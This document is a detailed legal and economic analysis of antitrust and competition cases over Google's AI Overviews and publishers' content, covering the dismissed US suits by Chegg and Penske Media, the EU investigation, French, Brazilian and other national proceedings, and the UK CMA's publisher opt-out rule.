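The ruling that search and AI Overviews are one product is easier to dispute than the ruling on who buys what. Many people now get AI answers from chatbots without a page of search results, which suggests some demand for AI answers separate from search. Penske Media argued in its February 2026 brief that the two were separate products. It relied on *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), in which the US Supreme Court accepted that photocopier parts and repairs could be separate products. It also cited a 2025 ruling in a California suit against Google by Yelp, which publishes reviews of local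 businesses.

Mehta was not persuaded and again treated search and its AI features as one integrated product, according to *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (Singh, 2026). He also rejected Chegg and Penske's claim that Google tied search traffic to permission to use their content for AI, because Google does not promise publishers any traffic, even if their sites are in its index.

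### Why reciprocal dealing failed

Chegg and Penske relied mainly on reciprocal dealing, in which each side supplies something to the other. Penske cited *Betaseed v. U & I* (1982), a case about a sugar company that allegedly bought beets only from farmers who planted its seed. The farmers needed to sell their beets, so the company could use its power as a buyer to sell them seed. Penske said Google similarly used publishers' need for search traffic to obtain their content for AI.

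Penske called the original trade of content for visits a "fundamental fair exchange" and said Google had used its monopoly to make the exchange coercive. Penske argued that the arrangement was unlawful per se or, failing that, under the rule of reason. To establish standing, it said Google underpaid it for content and deprived it of visits.

As a fallback, Penske also relied on *Blue Shield v. McCready* (1982). In that case, an insurer had refused to pay for treatment by psychologists, allegedly to protect psychiatrists from competition. The Supreme Court let a patient sue, although she was not a competitor, because refusing to pay her was the means of harming the psychologists. A publisher could similarly argue that Google harms competing publishers or AI companies by taking its content.

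To establish standing, Chegg called itself a direct victim and argued that in a competitive search market it could refuse to deal with Google and rely on traffic from other search engines, according to MLex's *Chegg urges US judge to reject Google's move to dismiss antitrust case* (2025).

Google replied that it had never agreed to provide traffic in exchange for content. Mehta accepted this without oral argument, which he called "unnecessary" in an order quoted in MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument*. He wrote that the companies had shown only that they expected traffic, and that "an expectation is not an agreement". According to *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* (Schwartz, 2026), the companies had alleged no negotiated terms, no commitments and no communications in which both sides agreed to anything. Mehta thought they had only described how a search engine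 works.

He also found that publishers had "voluntarily acceded" to a price of zero when they let Google crawl their pages (Tobitt, 2026, *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google*). Publishers find this the hardest part of the ruling to accept. Their choice was voluntary only in a narrow sense, because the alternative was to lose their place in search. Penske had said that this would be "devastating", and that its income from affiliate links in unpaid search results had already fallen by more than a third from its peak by the end of 2024.

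The facts supported Mehta on the question of agreement, though, because a site can enter the index without anyone at Google knowing its name. The beet company had to deal with each farmer, so a farmer could point to a condition of sale. A company powerful enough to take what it wants through an automatic process leaves no such record. The publishers with the least room to negotiate may therefore find it hardest to prove an agreement under Section 1.

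Both companies also made claims under Section 2, which does not require an agreement. Penske accused Google of maintaining its search monopoly, extending it into other markets and trying to monopolise a new one. The attempted monopolisation claim failed because the companies had defined the market too vaguely, according to *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026), a report on a Japanese media news site.

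### Google's right to choose its terms and improve its product

Google also argued that it had no obligation to index publishers' content on the terms they preferred (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). American law generally lets even a monopolist decide whom to deal with. In the leading case, *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court refused to hold a telephone company liable under the Sherman Act for giving competitors poor access to its network. The justices worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and leave courts to set prices and terms, which courts are poorly suited to do.

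The Supreme Court recognized a narrow exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), where the owner of three ski mountains stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth. It refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at the full retail price, which suggested that it was giving up profit to hurt the smaller company. Publishers would struggle to use this exception, because Google still lists their pages and would probably keep doing so for free.

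Penske argued that the refusal-to-deal rule did not apply, citing *Chase Manufacturing v. Johns Manville* (2023), in which an insulation maker allegedly threatened to stop supplying distributors if they bought from a new competitor. A company may be free to refuse a customer and still break the law by imposing a condition on that customer. Penske argued that Google is willing to deal with publishers, but only if it gets their content for AI. The distinction is reasonable, but the argument still depends on whether Google has imposed a condition that a court will recognise.

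A second defence is that AI Overviews make search better. In *Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco* (2010), a federal appeals court in California held that a real product improvement does not by itself violate Section 2, even if it hurts competitors. The court also refused to weigh the improvement against the harm. People who want to keep product design out of antitrust cases also oppose this weighing. They argue that judges have no good way to measure how much a new feature is worth, and that the threat of triple damages could lead companies to drop features users would have liked. Almost any improvement to a results page takes visits from other sites, as a currency converter does from currency sites and a weather box does from forecasters.

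The government's 1998 case against Microsoft shows that the protection has limits. The appeals court in Washington, whose decisions bind Mehta, said that judges should be very sceptical of claims that a product's design harms competition. It still held Microsoft liable for some of its design choices, including making its web browser hard to remove from Windows, because Microsoft had offered no good reason for them. Google can offer a reason for AI Overviews. Publishers can partly answer it with the click experiment, in which users were no less satisfied without the summaries, but that evidence is too weak to prove that AI Overviews have no value.

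Publishers have a better reply if they accept that Google may show AI answers and object only to how it obtains the material for them. A court would then have to decide what permission Google needs, which is closer to an ordinary question about terms of supply.

### Google as a buyer that ties two uses of content

Madhavi Singh, a competition lawyer, and Fiona Scott Morton, an economist at Yale, have proposed a claim of this kind. They regard Google as a buyer with monopsony power over publishers. Singh argues that Google acquires content for two separate purposes, to index it for search and to train and ground AI, and that a publisher that wants its pages indexed must also supply them for AI.

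Ordinary tying makes a customer buy a second product, whereas this tie makes a supplier hand one over. Suppose the only mill in a valley refuses a farmer's wheat unless she also gives it her straw. She might have sold the straw to someone else or kept it, but she cannot afford to lose the sale of her wheat. Publishers are in the farmer's position, since many would refuse to supply content for AI answers, or would charge for it, if Google would still index their pages.

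#### Standing and separate products

The theory deals well with the objection that publishers do not belong to the search market, because it places the harm in the market for content, where publishers sell and Google buys. The Helena court itself accepted that suppliers can sue when buyers form a cartel to hold down what they pay. A court would have to extend this to a single powerful buyer, which is a fairly small step. In 2022 another judge in the same courthouse blocked a merger between Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster because it would have reduced the advances that publishers pay authors. The government brought that case, so it did not need antitrust standing, but the judge treated harm to suppliers as harm to competition.

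The question of separate products also changes if the tie is between two uses of content. Mehta asked whether users want AI Overviews apart from search. Here the question is whether anyone acquires content for one use and not the other. AI companies do, and Singh notes that many of them have made licensing deals with publishers. Search engines also indexed pages for decades before they wrote answers from them.

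The line between indexing a page for search and using it in AI summaries is less clear in practice. Google displayed snippets and featured snippets long before it had AI Overviews, and it uses the same copy of a page for all of them. A court would have to decide where indexing ends. But Google has made that easier by offering controls that separate the two uses, which would also make it hard for Google to argue that they are inseparable.

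#### Whether Google buys anything

Mehta has said twice that publishers make no sale. If they merely leave their pages open and Google copies them, Google is not a buyer and has no purchases to tie together. Singh replies that tying depends on a condition, not on an agreed exchange. As evidence of a condition, a publisher could cite Google's guidance for site owners, which said that a page eligible for an ordinary result with a snippet was also eligible for AI answers. This is easier to prove than a promise of traffic, but it is less certain that a judge would call it a condition, since Mehta has described tying as a kind of agreement.

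The price of zero may be less of an obstacle. People pay nothing to search with Google, yet Mehta still found that general search is a market and that Google monopolises it. If a market can exist where users pay nothing for a service, one can presumably exist where a buyer pays nothing for an input. A publisher would still need some idea of what the price would otherwise be.

Suppose AI companies with no search traffic to offer pay a newspaper $20,000 a year to use its articles, and Google pays nothing. The newspaper could argue that Google underpays it by up to $20,000. Google would answer that the AI companies are paying partly to avoid copyright suits, that Google sends readers to the newspaper, and that Google could easily do without one newspaper. If search engines faced more competition, the price might rise to $5,000, or it might stay close to zero if other publishers' work could replace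 the newspaper's.

#### Harm to competition

A monopolist can charge high prices without violating Section 2, and paying suppliers low prices is much the same thing in reverse. The plaintiff must also show that Google's conduct shuts out competitors, and this is where the publishers' theory is weakest. Mehta saw no sign of such exclusion in the newspapers' case. Google's use of an article leaves it available to others, and he noted that Bing and DuckDuckGo could acquire the same content just as Google does.

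A publisher could answer that Bing cannot get publishers' articles on the same terms as Google. Google obtains material for AI answers without paying, even from publishers that block or charge other AI companies. A start-up has to pay for the same articles or give worse answers without them. Over time, this could protect Google's position in search from the competitors most likely to threaten it. The CMA's finding that rivals cannot match the way Google obtains content supports this argument.

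But the effect could be small. Many AI companies have trained on web pages without paying for them, and ChatGPT has grown very quickly despite its licensing costs. A plaintiff would need evidence that free content significantly affects the quality or price of Google's AI answers compared with those of its rivals. Nobody has yet presented such evidence to an American court. If it exists, much of it is probably in the companies' own records.

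Google's new controls also reduce what such a claim could achieve. A publisher that has access to the switch for AI answers can use it with Google-Extended to refuse most AI uses of its pages and still keep its search listing. It could still seek damages for the years before the switch, but a court might see little reason to order Google to do what it has mostly done already. The remaining dispute would be about payment, and about publishers that opt out but still lose readers to AI answers based on other sites.

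Singh thinks the government should bring this case. Unlike publishers, the federal antitrust agencies do not have to prove antitrust standing, and they can demand documents before they sue, so they could look for evidence of harm to competitors before drafting a complaint. But a court denied the government's request for a publisher opt-out in 2025, and the government might not want to bring an untested claim while its main case against Google is on appeal.

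### What remains undecided

Judge Mehta's September ruling dismissed the publishers' cases because their theories did not meet the requirements of existing law, as PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) reports. Bryant's *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (2026) describes the ruling too broadly, as a finding that antitrust laws do not apply to AI overviews of news stories. Mehta did not rule that Google may use its power over search however it likes to obtain content. He wrote that he did not take the alleged harms "lightly", and he did not find that the publishers were wrong about their losses.

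Other judges can disagree with him, because one federal trial court's decision does not bind another. But all three publishers' cases went to the judge who knows Google's search business best, so a different court would probably read his opinions closely. The appeals court in Washington could also overrule him. The order in the Helena case was final and appealable, and Chegg and Penske could appeal as well. No appeal by either company had been reported by early December 2026. The usual deadline is 30 days after the final judgment, so if either appealed, it probably did so by the end of October.

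Penske argued that Google was unjustly enriched by Penske's content, a state-law claim that does not depend on market power. 久遠 reports that the court dismissed the state-law claims without deciding their merits. Federal judges often do this after dismissing the federal claims, and the plaintiff can usually still try a state court.

The rulings also left copyright untouched. A publisher that loses an antitrust case can still argue that Google copied its work unlawfully.

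Jason Kint, who heads the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, complained that publishers had raised the same harm in the government's case and then in their own suits, and that neither had dealt with it. Rao (2026) reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that Mehta thought Congress or regulators might be better placed to act. Mehta wrote that antitrust law could not stand in for legislation on the economic harm that innovation may cause.

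## Abuse-of-dominance cases in the European Union and elsewhere

American antitrust law rarely helps a supplier whose only complaint is a bad deal from a monopolist, which is a large part of why publishers lost in Washington. In the European Union, the bad deal can itself be unlawful. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant companies to abuse their position, and its first example of abuse is imposing "unfair purchase or selling prices or other unfair trading conditions", which lawyers call exploitation. Article 102 also covers exclusion, meaning conduct that shuts out rivals. Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers only exclusion.

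The procedure also suits publishers better. A publisher can complain to the European Commission, which can demand a company's internal documents, decide whether it broke the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The publisher must show a legitimate interest, but this is much easier than establishing antitrust standing in the United States. The publisher also doesn't need a complete case before the Commission looks at the company's documents. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts.

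### How European law judges unfair terms

The leading cases depend on whether a dominant company demanded more than it needed. In *BRT v SABAM* (1974), a Belgian society that collected royalties for songwriters required its members to hand over all their present and future rights. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepted that such a society needs broad rights to bargain with broadcasters, but held that it could abuse its position by taking more than that purpose required. In *Tetra Pak* (1996), the Court upheld a fine on a packaging company that required customers to use only its cartons in the machines it sold them.

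The Commission gave a fuller version of the test for unfair terms in 2024, when it fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for stopping music apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. Under this test, a term is unfair if a dominant company imposes it, it harms trading partners or consumers, and it is unnecessary for a legitimate aim or goes further than that aim requires. The Commission said it did not have to show that smaller companies avoid such terms. Apple appealed the decision.

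Unfair prices are harder to prove. Under *United Brands* (1978), courts and regulators compare a seller's price with its costs and then consider whether the price is unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. Publishers complain instead that a buyer pays too little. In the closest precedent, *CICCE* (1985), a film industry body complained that French television companies paid unfairly low fees for films. The Commission rejected the complaint and the Court agreed, because films vary so much in value that an average fee could not show that the fee for any particular film was unfair. This precedent is discouraging for publishers because news articles vary in value at least as much as films.

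### The Commission's case on unfair terms

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Google on 9 December 2025 (case AT.40983). According to its *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, the Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on web publishers and YouTube creators, and whether it gives itself privileged access to their content, putting rival AI developers at a disadvantage. In remarks carried by LexisNexis, Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, spoke mainly of "unfair trading conditions on publishers".

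The Commission suspects that Google uses publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and that publishers cannot refuse without losing access to Google Search. Dominance should be the easiest part to prove, since the Commission found Google dominant in search in 2017 and no rival has come close since. To show that Google imposed the terms, the Commission could point out that before June 2026 sites had no way to keep a page out of AI answers without also harming its ordinary listing. As evidence of harm, it can cite the randomised American experiment on lost clicks and ask Google for the company's own tests.

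Google's best defence may be that the terms were necessary because AI is integral to search. But the opt-out switch it introduced in June 2026 makes it hard to argue that a search engine cannot separate AI answers from ordinary results. Google could say it needed time to build the switch, which might excuse imposing the terms for a few months.

The terms are easier to find on YouTube than on the open web, because everyone who uploads a video accepts a written contract, whereas a newspaper merely leaves its pages open. The Commission notes that this contract obliges creators to let Google use their data for several purposes, including training AI models, and that Google does not pay them for this. YouTube has to copy a video to show it but does not need to train a general AI model on it, so requiring creators to allow that training resembles the demand in the *SABAM* case.

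But the YouTube claim has its own weakness. The 2017 finding of dominance concerned search, so the Commission would have to show that YouTube is dominant in a market where it deals with creators. Google would presumably answer that creators can use TikTok or Instagram instead. It could add that YouTube hosts their videos for free and shares advertising revenue with many of them, which makes the overall bargain look less one-sided than the newspapers' bargain with Google Search.

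### Privileged access to content

The claim about rival AI developers concerns exclusion, so the Commission must show that Google's conduct can restrict competition, not only that Google gained an advantage.

On the open web, Google has an advantage because publishers can realistically refuse a start-up but not Google. If they could refuse Google as easily as they refuse others, most of that advantage would disappear, so the exclusion claim depends largely on the claim about unfair terms.

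On YouTube, Google creates the privilege directly by barring rival developers from training on the videos while reserving that use for itself in its contract with creators. To challenge this, the Commission would still have to address the rules on refusing access. In *Bronner* (1998), the Court held that a newspaper group did not have to deliver a competitor's paper unless its delivery network was indispensable. *Android Auto* (2025) concerned Google's refusal to make its in-car system work with an app for charging electric cars. The Court relaxed the indispensability requirement for a platform that a company had built for other companies' apps. YouTube falls between the two cases because Google built it for other people's videos but not for AI developers who want to copy them. The Commission could also argue that rivals are not seeking access to Google's property, since creators own the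 videos and some might gladly license them to a rival.

It would then need evidence that the videos matter. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train a model. This suggests that the videos are valuable, but also that the ban did not stop a determined rival from using them. The disadvantage is probably greatest for models that generate video, since transcripts are of little use for learning how things move.

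The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for the largest platforms without requiring proof of abuse. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that an order under the Act lets rival search engines and AI chatbots get Google's search data for five years at cost-based prices. The data can help a competitor learn what people search for, but it does not give the competitor a newspaper's articles or a creator's videos.

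### The current stage of the investigation

In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new opt-out switch for AI search. According to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), the Commission asked whether they would use the switch and what would influence their decision, with replies due by 28 August. The answers could determine the outcome of the case. The Commission also asked about Google's decision to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. The more room AI answers take up in Google Search, the less an ordinary listing is worth to a publisher that opts out of them.

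Publishers have also complained to the EU about Google's AI Overviews. The European Publishers Council filed a complaint in February (Business Recorder, *Google hit by European publishers' complaint to EU over AI Overviews*). On 29 October, five French groups representing magazines, trade titles, independent news sites and other online businesses announced another. They promised documentary evidence gathered since AI Overviews reached France on 22 July, but their public statement contained no traffic figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

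As of early December 2026, news outlets had reported no formal charges, which the Commission must send a company before fining it. Google could try to avoid charges by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding without deciding whether Google broke the law. Google announced the switch in a blog post and could later change or withdraw it in the EU unless it becomes a binding commitment.

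In July 2026 the Commission also found that Google had broken the Digital Markets Act by favouring its own services in search results, but that finding does not cover AI Overviews, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*.

A pending court case could affect how much the Commission has to prove. A lower court annulled a €1.49 billion fine over Google's advertising contracts with publishers, but in November 2026 Juliane Kokott, an adviser to the Court of Justice, said the lower court had been wrong to demand an examination of each contract (Rijo, 2026, *EU adviser says court was wrong to scrap Google's €1.49bn AdSense fine*). The Court often follows its advisers but does not have to. If it agrees with Kokott, the Commission could more safely rely on the combined effect of terms that apply to thousands of sites. The case is about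 exclusion, though, so deciding what a fair price is would still be difficult.

### The French fine and what followed

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, came to address AI through an older dispute about news extracts. A 2019 French law, based on an EU directive, gives press publishers a right to payment when platforms reuse their content. Google responded by asking publishers to license their extracts for free. In April 2020, the Autorité ordered Google to negotiate in good faith. It fined the company €500 million in July 2021 for failing to do so, and accepted binding commitments from it in June 2022.

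In March 2024 France's Autorité de la concurrence fined Google another €250 million for breaking some of its earlier commitments. The Autorité's *Related rights* describes how Google used press content to train the model behind Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, and to ground and display Bard's answers, without telling the publishers or the Autorité. Until Google-Extended appeared on 28 September 2023, a publisher could keep its work out of Bard only by blocking all Google crawling, including for Search and Google News. The Autorité found that Google had thereby weakened publishers in their negotiations over payment.

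This closely resembles the later complaint about AI Overviews, but the decision is a limited precedent. Google had broken its own promises and agreed not to contest the facts in return for a settlement. The fine also covered several failures unrelated to AI, such as opaque payment calculations. The Autorité expressly left open whether publishers' right to payment applies to AI services.

By July 2026 the authority's president, Benoît Cœuré, was less cautious. He said that protected content used by AI Overviews must be paid for under that right, according to CEPIC's *Google's AI services* (2026), the English text of a statement by the newspaper association APIG. He made the remark at a press conference about Meta, so it does not bind Google. The Autorité ordered Meta to resume good-faith negotiations with publishers and to hand over the information needed to assess its payment offers within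 15 days, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Droits voisins* (2026).

APIG, which represents nearly 300 newspapers, complained about Google on 11 August. It wants the Autorité to treat Google as it treated Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). APIG says that Google launched its AI answers before any real negotiation and offered publishers only an update to their existing licence or a technical withdrawal that would make them less visible. Google told French media that publishers can choose whether to appear and that it has revised its payments to account for content in AI answers (Duchêne, 2026, *Google AI summaries*). Both accounts of the withdrawal could be accurate, because a newspaper that opts out may keep its rank among the links but be missing from the answer above them.

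APIG also cites an estimate of 33% to 38% from Arcom, the French media regulator. In Duchêne's report, this is the share of traffic that sites lose because of AI summaries, but in CEPIC's English text, it is the share of their traffic loss that is due to the summaries. If a site had lost 20% of its traffic, CEPIC's version would mean that AI summaries caused a loss of only about 7% of its original traffic.

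When the Commission opens a case, national authorities lose the power to apply EU competition rules to the same practices. This may be why APIG asked the Autorité to enforce the 2022 commitments, which were already in force, while the five other French groups took their complaints to the Commission.

### What is content worth if nobody has sold it?

Google said that the Commission's investigation risked stifling innovation in a very competitive market. According to Global Voices' *Brazil opens investigation on Google over its AI's impact* (2026), Google said that Brazil's authority had misunderstood its products, and that they link to varied sources and send billions of clicks to websites. Neither response addresses what a fair price would be, and publishers have not settled that question either.

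Suppose an AI Overview uses a newspaper's article to tell a resident why the swimming pool is closing, and carries no advertisement. Google earns nothing directly from the article, but a useful answer may keep her using Google, and next week she may click on a plumber's advertisement. French officials call such income indirect revenue. They concluded that it was the largest part of what Google earned from displaying press content, while Google treated it as marginal in its offers.

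The Autorité also objected that Google's formula treated publishers in different situations alike and paid nothing to those below a minimum threshold. A formula that avoided both faults would have to value each publisher's contribution, which was the difficulty with the film fees in *CICCE*. Germany's competition authority declined to examine whether Google's payments for press content were adequate, partly because a specialist arbitration board already existed for such disputes.

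The Commission could avoid setting a price by treating publishers' lack of a right to refuse as the unfair term, requiring Google to grant it, and leaving payment to negotiation. This would be much easier to defend in court than a set price. Publishers would gain control but might not gain income.

Publishers themselves have given some support to the concern about slowing useful products. Google brought AI Overviews to Germany and several other EU countries in March 2025, about 16 months before it brought them to France. GESTE's *Google AI Overviews AI Mode* (2026), a statement by French online publishers, says that the 2022 commitments very probably delayed the French launch by several months. It is unclear how much this harmed French users, since the American experiment gave only weak evidence on how much the summaries help people. Requiring an opt-out should cause less delay than ordering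 Google to agree on payment with hundreds of publishers before launch.

Lars-Hendrik Röller, a former chief competition economist at the Commission, argued in 2007 that authorities should bring exploitation cases only in markets where entry is difficult, competition will not correct the problem and no better remedy or regulator exists. General search is difficult to enter. It is less clear that it meets the other two conditions, because chatbots may yet weaken Google, and copyright bodies and the Digital Markets Act offer other ways to address the problem.

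### Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, has come closer than any other authority outside Europe to adopting the exploitation theory. In 2019, it began an inquiry into Google's use of news, when the dispute was about headlines and extracts. Its investigators looked for exclusion, found insufficient evidence and recommended closing the case. But on 23 April 2026, CADE announced that its tribunal had voted unanimously to continue it.

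Diogo Thomson de Andrade, the acting president of Brazil's competition authority, persuaded his colleagues that AI summaries had changed Google's conduct and that it might be exploitative. He proposed examining whether publishers depend on Google, whether Google imposes the terms, whether it extracts value from their work and whether this causes appreciable harm to competition. He thought Article 36 of Brazil's competition law was broad enough to cover this, even though Brazil has few precedents. Another commissioner, Camila Cabral Pires Alves, warned that total traffic figures would not be enough. She asked for data broken down by search feature, type of query and kind of publisher, including how often people click and rephrase their searches.

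*Brazil's Competition Watchdog Opens Google Probe Over Publisher Pay* (Martins, 2026) reports that CADE will also examine whether outlets that opt out of AI Overviews lose visibility. CADE had formally opened the proceeding by 8 May and gave Google 30 days to submit its defence, according to MLex's *Google News administrative proceeding begins in Brazil* (2026).

India's Competition Commission ordered an investigation of Google in January 2022, after news publishers complained that it used their work on unfair terms and shared too little advertising revenue. Indian law, like Article 102, forbids dominant companies from imposing unfair conditions or prices. The order predates AI Overviews, but the publishers' dependence on Google was central to it.

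Japan's Fair Trade Commission can act against a company that is not dominant. The Antimonopoly Act bans companies from abusing a superior bargaining position. A company holds such a position if a trading partner would have to accept very unfavourable demands because losing the company's business would harm it so badly. In 2023 the commission warned that news platforms could break this rule by setting extremely low licence fees. In December 2025 it announced a survey of AI search to gather facts, without accusing any company of an offence.

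South Africa's competition authority used a market inquiry, which lets it propose remedies for a poorly functioning market without first proving that a company broke the law. The inquiry's final report, in November 2025, found that Google's bargaining power had contributed to the erosion of South African media. The remedies included giving publishers control over AI summaries.

| Place | Legal basis | Complaint | Main step so far |
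|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Article 102 | Unfair terms for publishers and creators; privileged access to their content | Commission questioned publishers about the opt-out, July 2026 |
| France | Google's binding commitments of 2022 | AI answers launched without prior agreement or specific payment | Newspapers complained, August 2026 |
| Brazil | Article 36 of the competition law | Google takes value from news without proportionate payment | CADE opened formal proceedings, May 2026 |
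| India | Section 4 of the Competition Act | Unfair terms and revenue sharing for news publishers | Authority ordered an investigation, January 2022 |
| Japan | Abuse of a superior bargaining position | AI search services may use articles without permission or payment | Authority announced a survey, December 2025 |
| South Africa | Market inquiry | Google gains more than a fair share of the value of news | Final report with remedies, November 2025 |

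### Could the facts that failed in Washington succeed here?

Judge Mehta dismissed Chegg's and Penske's reciprocal-dealing claims because an expectation of traffic is not an agreement. The lack of an agreement would matter much less under EU law, because Article 102 applies to what a dominant company does alone. His view that publishers "voluntarily acceded" to a price of zero would also carry less weight there. The Belgian songwriters had joined their society voluntarily, and the Court of Justice still asked whether the society had demanded too much of them.

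The newspapers also failed in Washington because their losses fell outside the search market and they had not shown that Google shut out rivals. An exploitation claim requires neither harm in the search market nor proof that rivals were shut out. In Brazil, CADE's investigators thought the evidence of exclusion too weak, but its tribunal then revived the case by treating similar conduct as possible exploitation. The tribunal has decided only that the theory deserves investigation.

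One of Mehta's doubts could also arise in Europe. Google could argue that if it merely copies pages that publishers leave open, it isn't trading with them and so imposes no trading condition. The Autorité treated Google as an unavoidable trading partner in the French dispute, but there a specific law gave publishers a right they could sell. The Commission would have to extend that reasoning to recipe sites and forums, which have no such right.

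The strongest European claim is therefore that, between the arrival of AI Overviews in the EU in 2025 and the introduction of the switch, Google made publishers accept a use of their work that was not necessary for listing their pages. This claim is narrower than the publishers' full complaint, and it has a good chance under the Apple test. A claim that Google must pay a particular amount is much less likely to succeed. The claim about privileged access to the web still lacks evidence of harm to rivals, as it did in America.

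Publishers could win compensation more easily if the Commission finds an infringement than if it accepts commitments from Google. National courts must accept an infringement finding, so a publisher that sues would need to prove only its loss and that Google's conduct caused it. If the Commission accepts commitments, the publisher would also have to prove the abuse.

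## The British rule that lets publishers withhold content from AI answers

The British rule lets publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI answers without giving up their ordinary search listings, but most publishers gain little by opting out unless many others do the same. The CMA took just over four months to turn the proposed rule into a binding one, because it did not have to prove that Google had abused its position. The European Commission opened its case on Google's AI answers in December 2025, and a year later news outlets had reported no charges.

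### How strategic market status works

The CMA can impose conduct requirements only on a company that it has designated as having strategic market status under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. A designation lasts five years, and the CMA can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking a requirement. The CMA has to justify the requirement, but it doesn't have to prove that the company's past conduct was unlawful, as a regulator must in an abuse case.

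The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, proposed the publisher rule on 28 January 2026 and imposed it on 3 June. It was the first conduct requirement the CMA had imposed on any company, according to its one-page summary, *The publisher conduct requirement*.

Under the Act, each rule the CMA imposes must promote fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and must be one of the types the Act permits. The CMA must also consider the benefits to consumers and show that the rule is proportionate. A rule fails that test if an equally effective rule would be less burdensome, or if its disadvantages are out of proportion to its aim.

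One permitted type, which closely resembles a ban on tying, allows the CMA to stop a designated company from requiring or encouraging users of one of its services to use another. The CMA relied on it to stop Google from making publishers accept AI features alongside ordinary search. In Washington, the tying claims failed partly because Judge Mehta saw AI Overviews as part of the search engine. The same view would not defeat the British rule, because this type also covers two parts of the same service, according to the official notes to the Act, which the CMA cites.

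### What publishers can withhold

The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give publishers control over their content, provide them with information and attribute their content. The controls must cover grounding, training and fine-tuning, in Google Search and in other products such as the Gemini assistant.

The January draft did not cover fine-tuning the models behind Google's search answers. Publishers objected that Google could fine-tune those models on pages it was no longer allowed to use for grounding. Google replied that it also used the models to rank pages, so leaving out a site's text could make them worse at judging that site's relevance. The CMA added fine-tuning to the final rule. By then Google had confirmed that when it fine-tuned models that only write search answers, it could leave out pages withheld through Google-Extended. Google doesn't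 have to remove pages that a model has already learned from, so an opt-out protects a newspaper's future reporting better than its archive.

A publisher that wants to refuse all these uses therefore needs two settings. Google's new switch keeps a site out of AI answers in Search, and Google-Extended covers training and the products outside Search. No setting lets a publisher accept AI Overviews but refuse AI Mode. Several publishers had asked for one, fearing they would have to accept AI Mode to keep their place in the more prominent Overviews. The CMA thought more settings would make the choice harder to understand and saw no evidence that publishers needed them.

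Publishers must be able to opt out by individual page and by directory, meaning a section of a site such as its recipes. A newspaper could withhold its investigations but leave its weather page available. Google argued that page-level control would force it to revisit pages constantly and would confuse users. The CMA saw no evidence that page-level control would require more crawling, and pointed out that Google already offered similar control for other purposes.

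Google may not lower a site's ranking or display its ordinary results differently because the site has opted out. The final rule also prohibits Google from retaliating in other countries against a site that opts out in the UK. However, the CMA accepted that a site that leaves AI Overviews may attract fewer clicks, which could in turn lower its ranking.

The ban on worse treatment also applies only to results outside the AI features. *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that Top Stories, Google's box of news articles, was appearing inside AI Overviews. The ban covers less of the results page as Google moves more of it into AI answers.

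The rule protects publishers in any country, but only for answers shown to users in the UK. A newspaper in Ohio can use it to keep its articles out of Google's AI answers in Leeds, but not in Ohio. The CMA included foreign publishers so that all sites competing for British readers would have the same options.

The rule also bars Google from getting around an opt-out, for example by paying another company to crawl the site. Google can still use open-source datasets that contain the withheld pages, although publishers complained that the legality of some of these datasets is disputed. The CMA replied that anyone can use such datasets, so Google's access to them doesn't depend on its power in search.

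### Data on AI answers

Google must tell each publisher how often its pages appear in AI answers, how many clicks they receive there and what share of appearances leads to a click. It must report these figures separately from those for ordinary results, but it may combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. Publishers wanted separate figures for the two features because they may send very different numbers of visitors. Google argued that people move between the two, so separate figures would be misleading and fluctuate too much.

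Google must also tell publishers which visits came from AI answers. A publisher can then check in its own records whether those visitors stay longer or subscribe more often than others. The CMA preferred this to a quality score calculated by Google, because publishers would trust their own measurements more. These measurements should help settle whether AI answers send websites better visitors, as Google claims.

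But a publisher cannot work out from these figures how many visits the overview took away. The CMA has seen the results of a randomised experiment in which Google compared results pages with and without AI Overviews and found that the overviews reduced clicks to publishers. The published document omits the size of the fall, and the rule does not require Google to disclose it.

### Attribution as a remedy

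Google must take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately and to give users a clear way to reach the source. The January draft referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google said it could not easily identify these sources and might have to show dozens of irrelevant links. The CMA dropped the phrase. It also decided against a special complaints process, because Google might have to deal with many sites. Google must instead explain how it selects sources and how publishers can report missing or inaccurate attribution.

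A newspaper that first reported a story therefore has no guarantee that Google will cite it. If Google links instead to another site's accurate account of the same facts, the attribution may still be correct.

Better attribution can still increase visits. According to Google data seen by the CMA, users became more than twice as likely to click a link inside an AI Overview between August 2024 and June 2025. The CMA thought design changes might be part of the reason. But few clicks come from these links. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 1,000 searches that showed an overview produced about 370 clicks to websites, of which about 26 came from links in the overview. Without the overview, there would have been about 620. If better links doubled the 26 clicks and nothing else changed, websites would recover only about a tenth of the 250 they lost.

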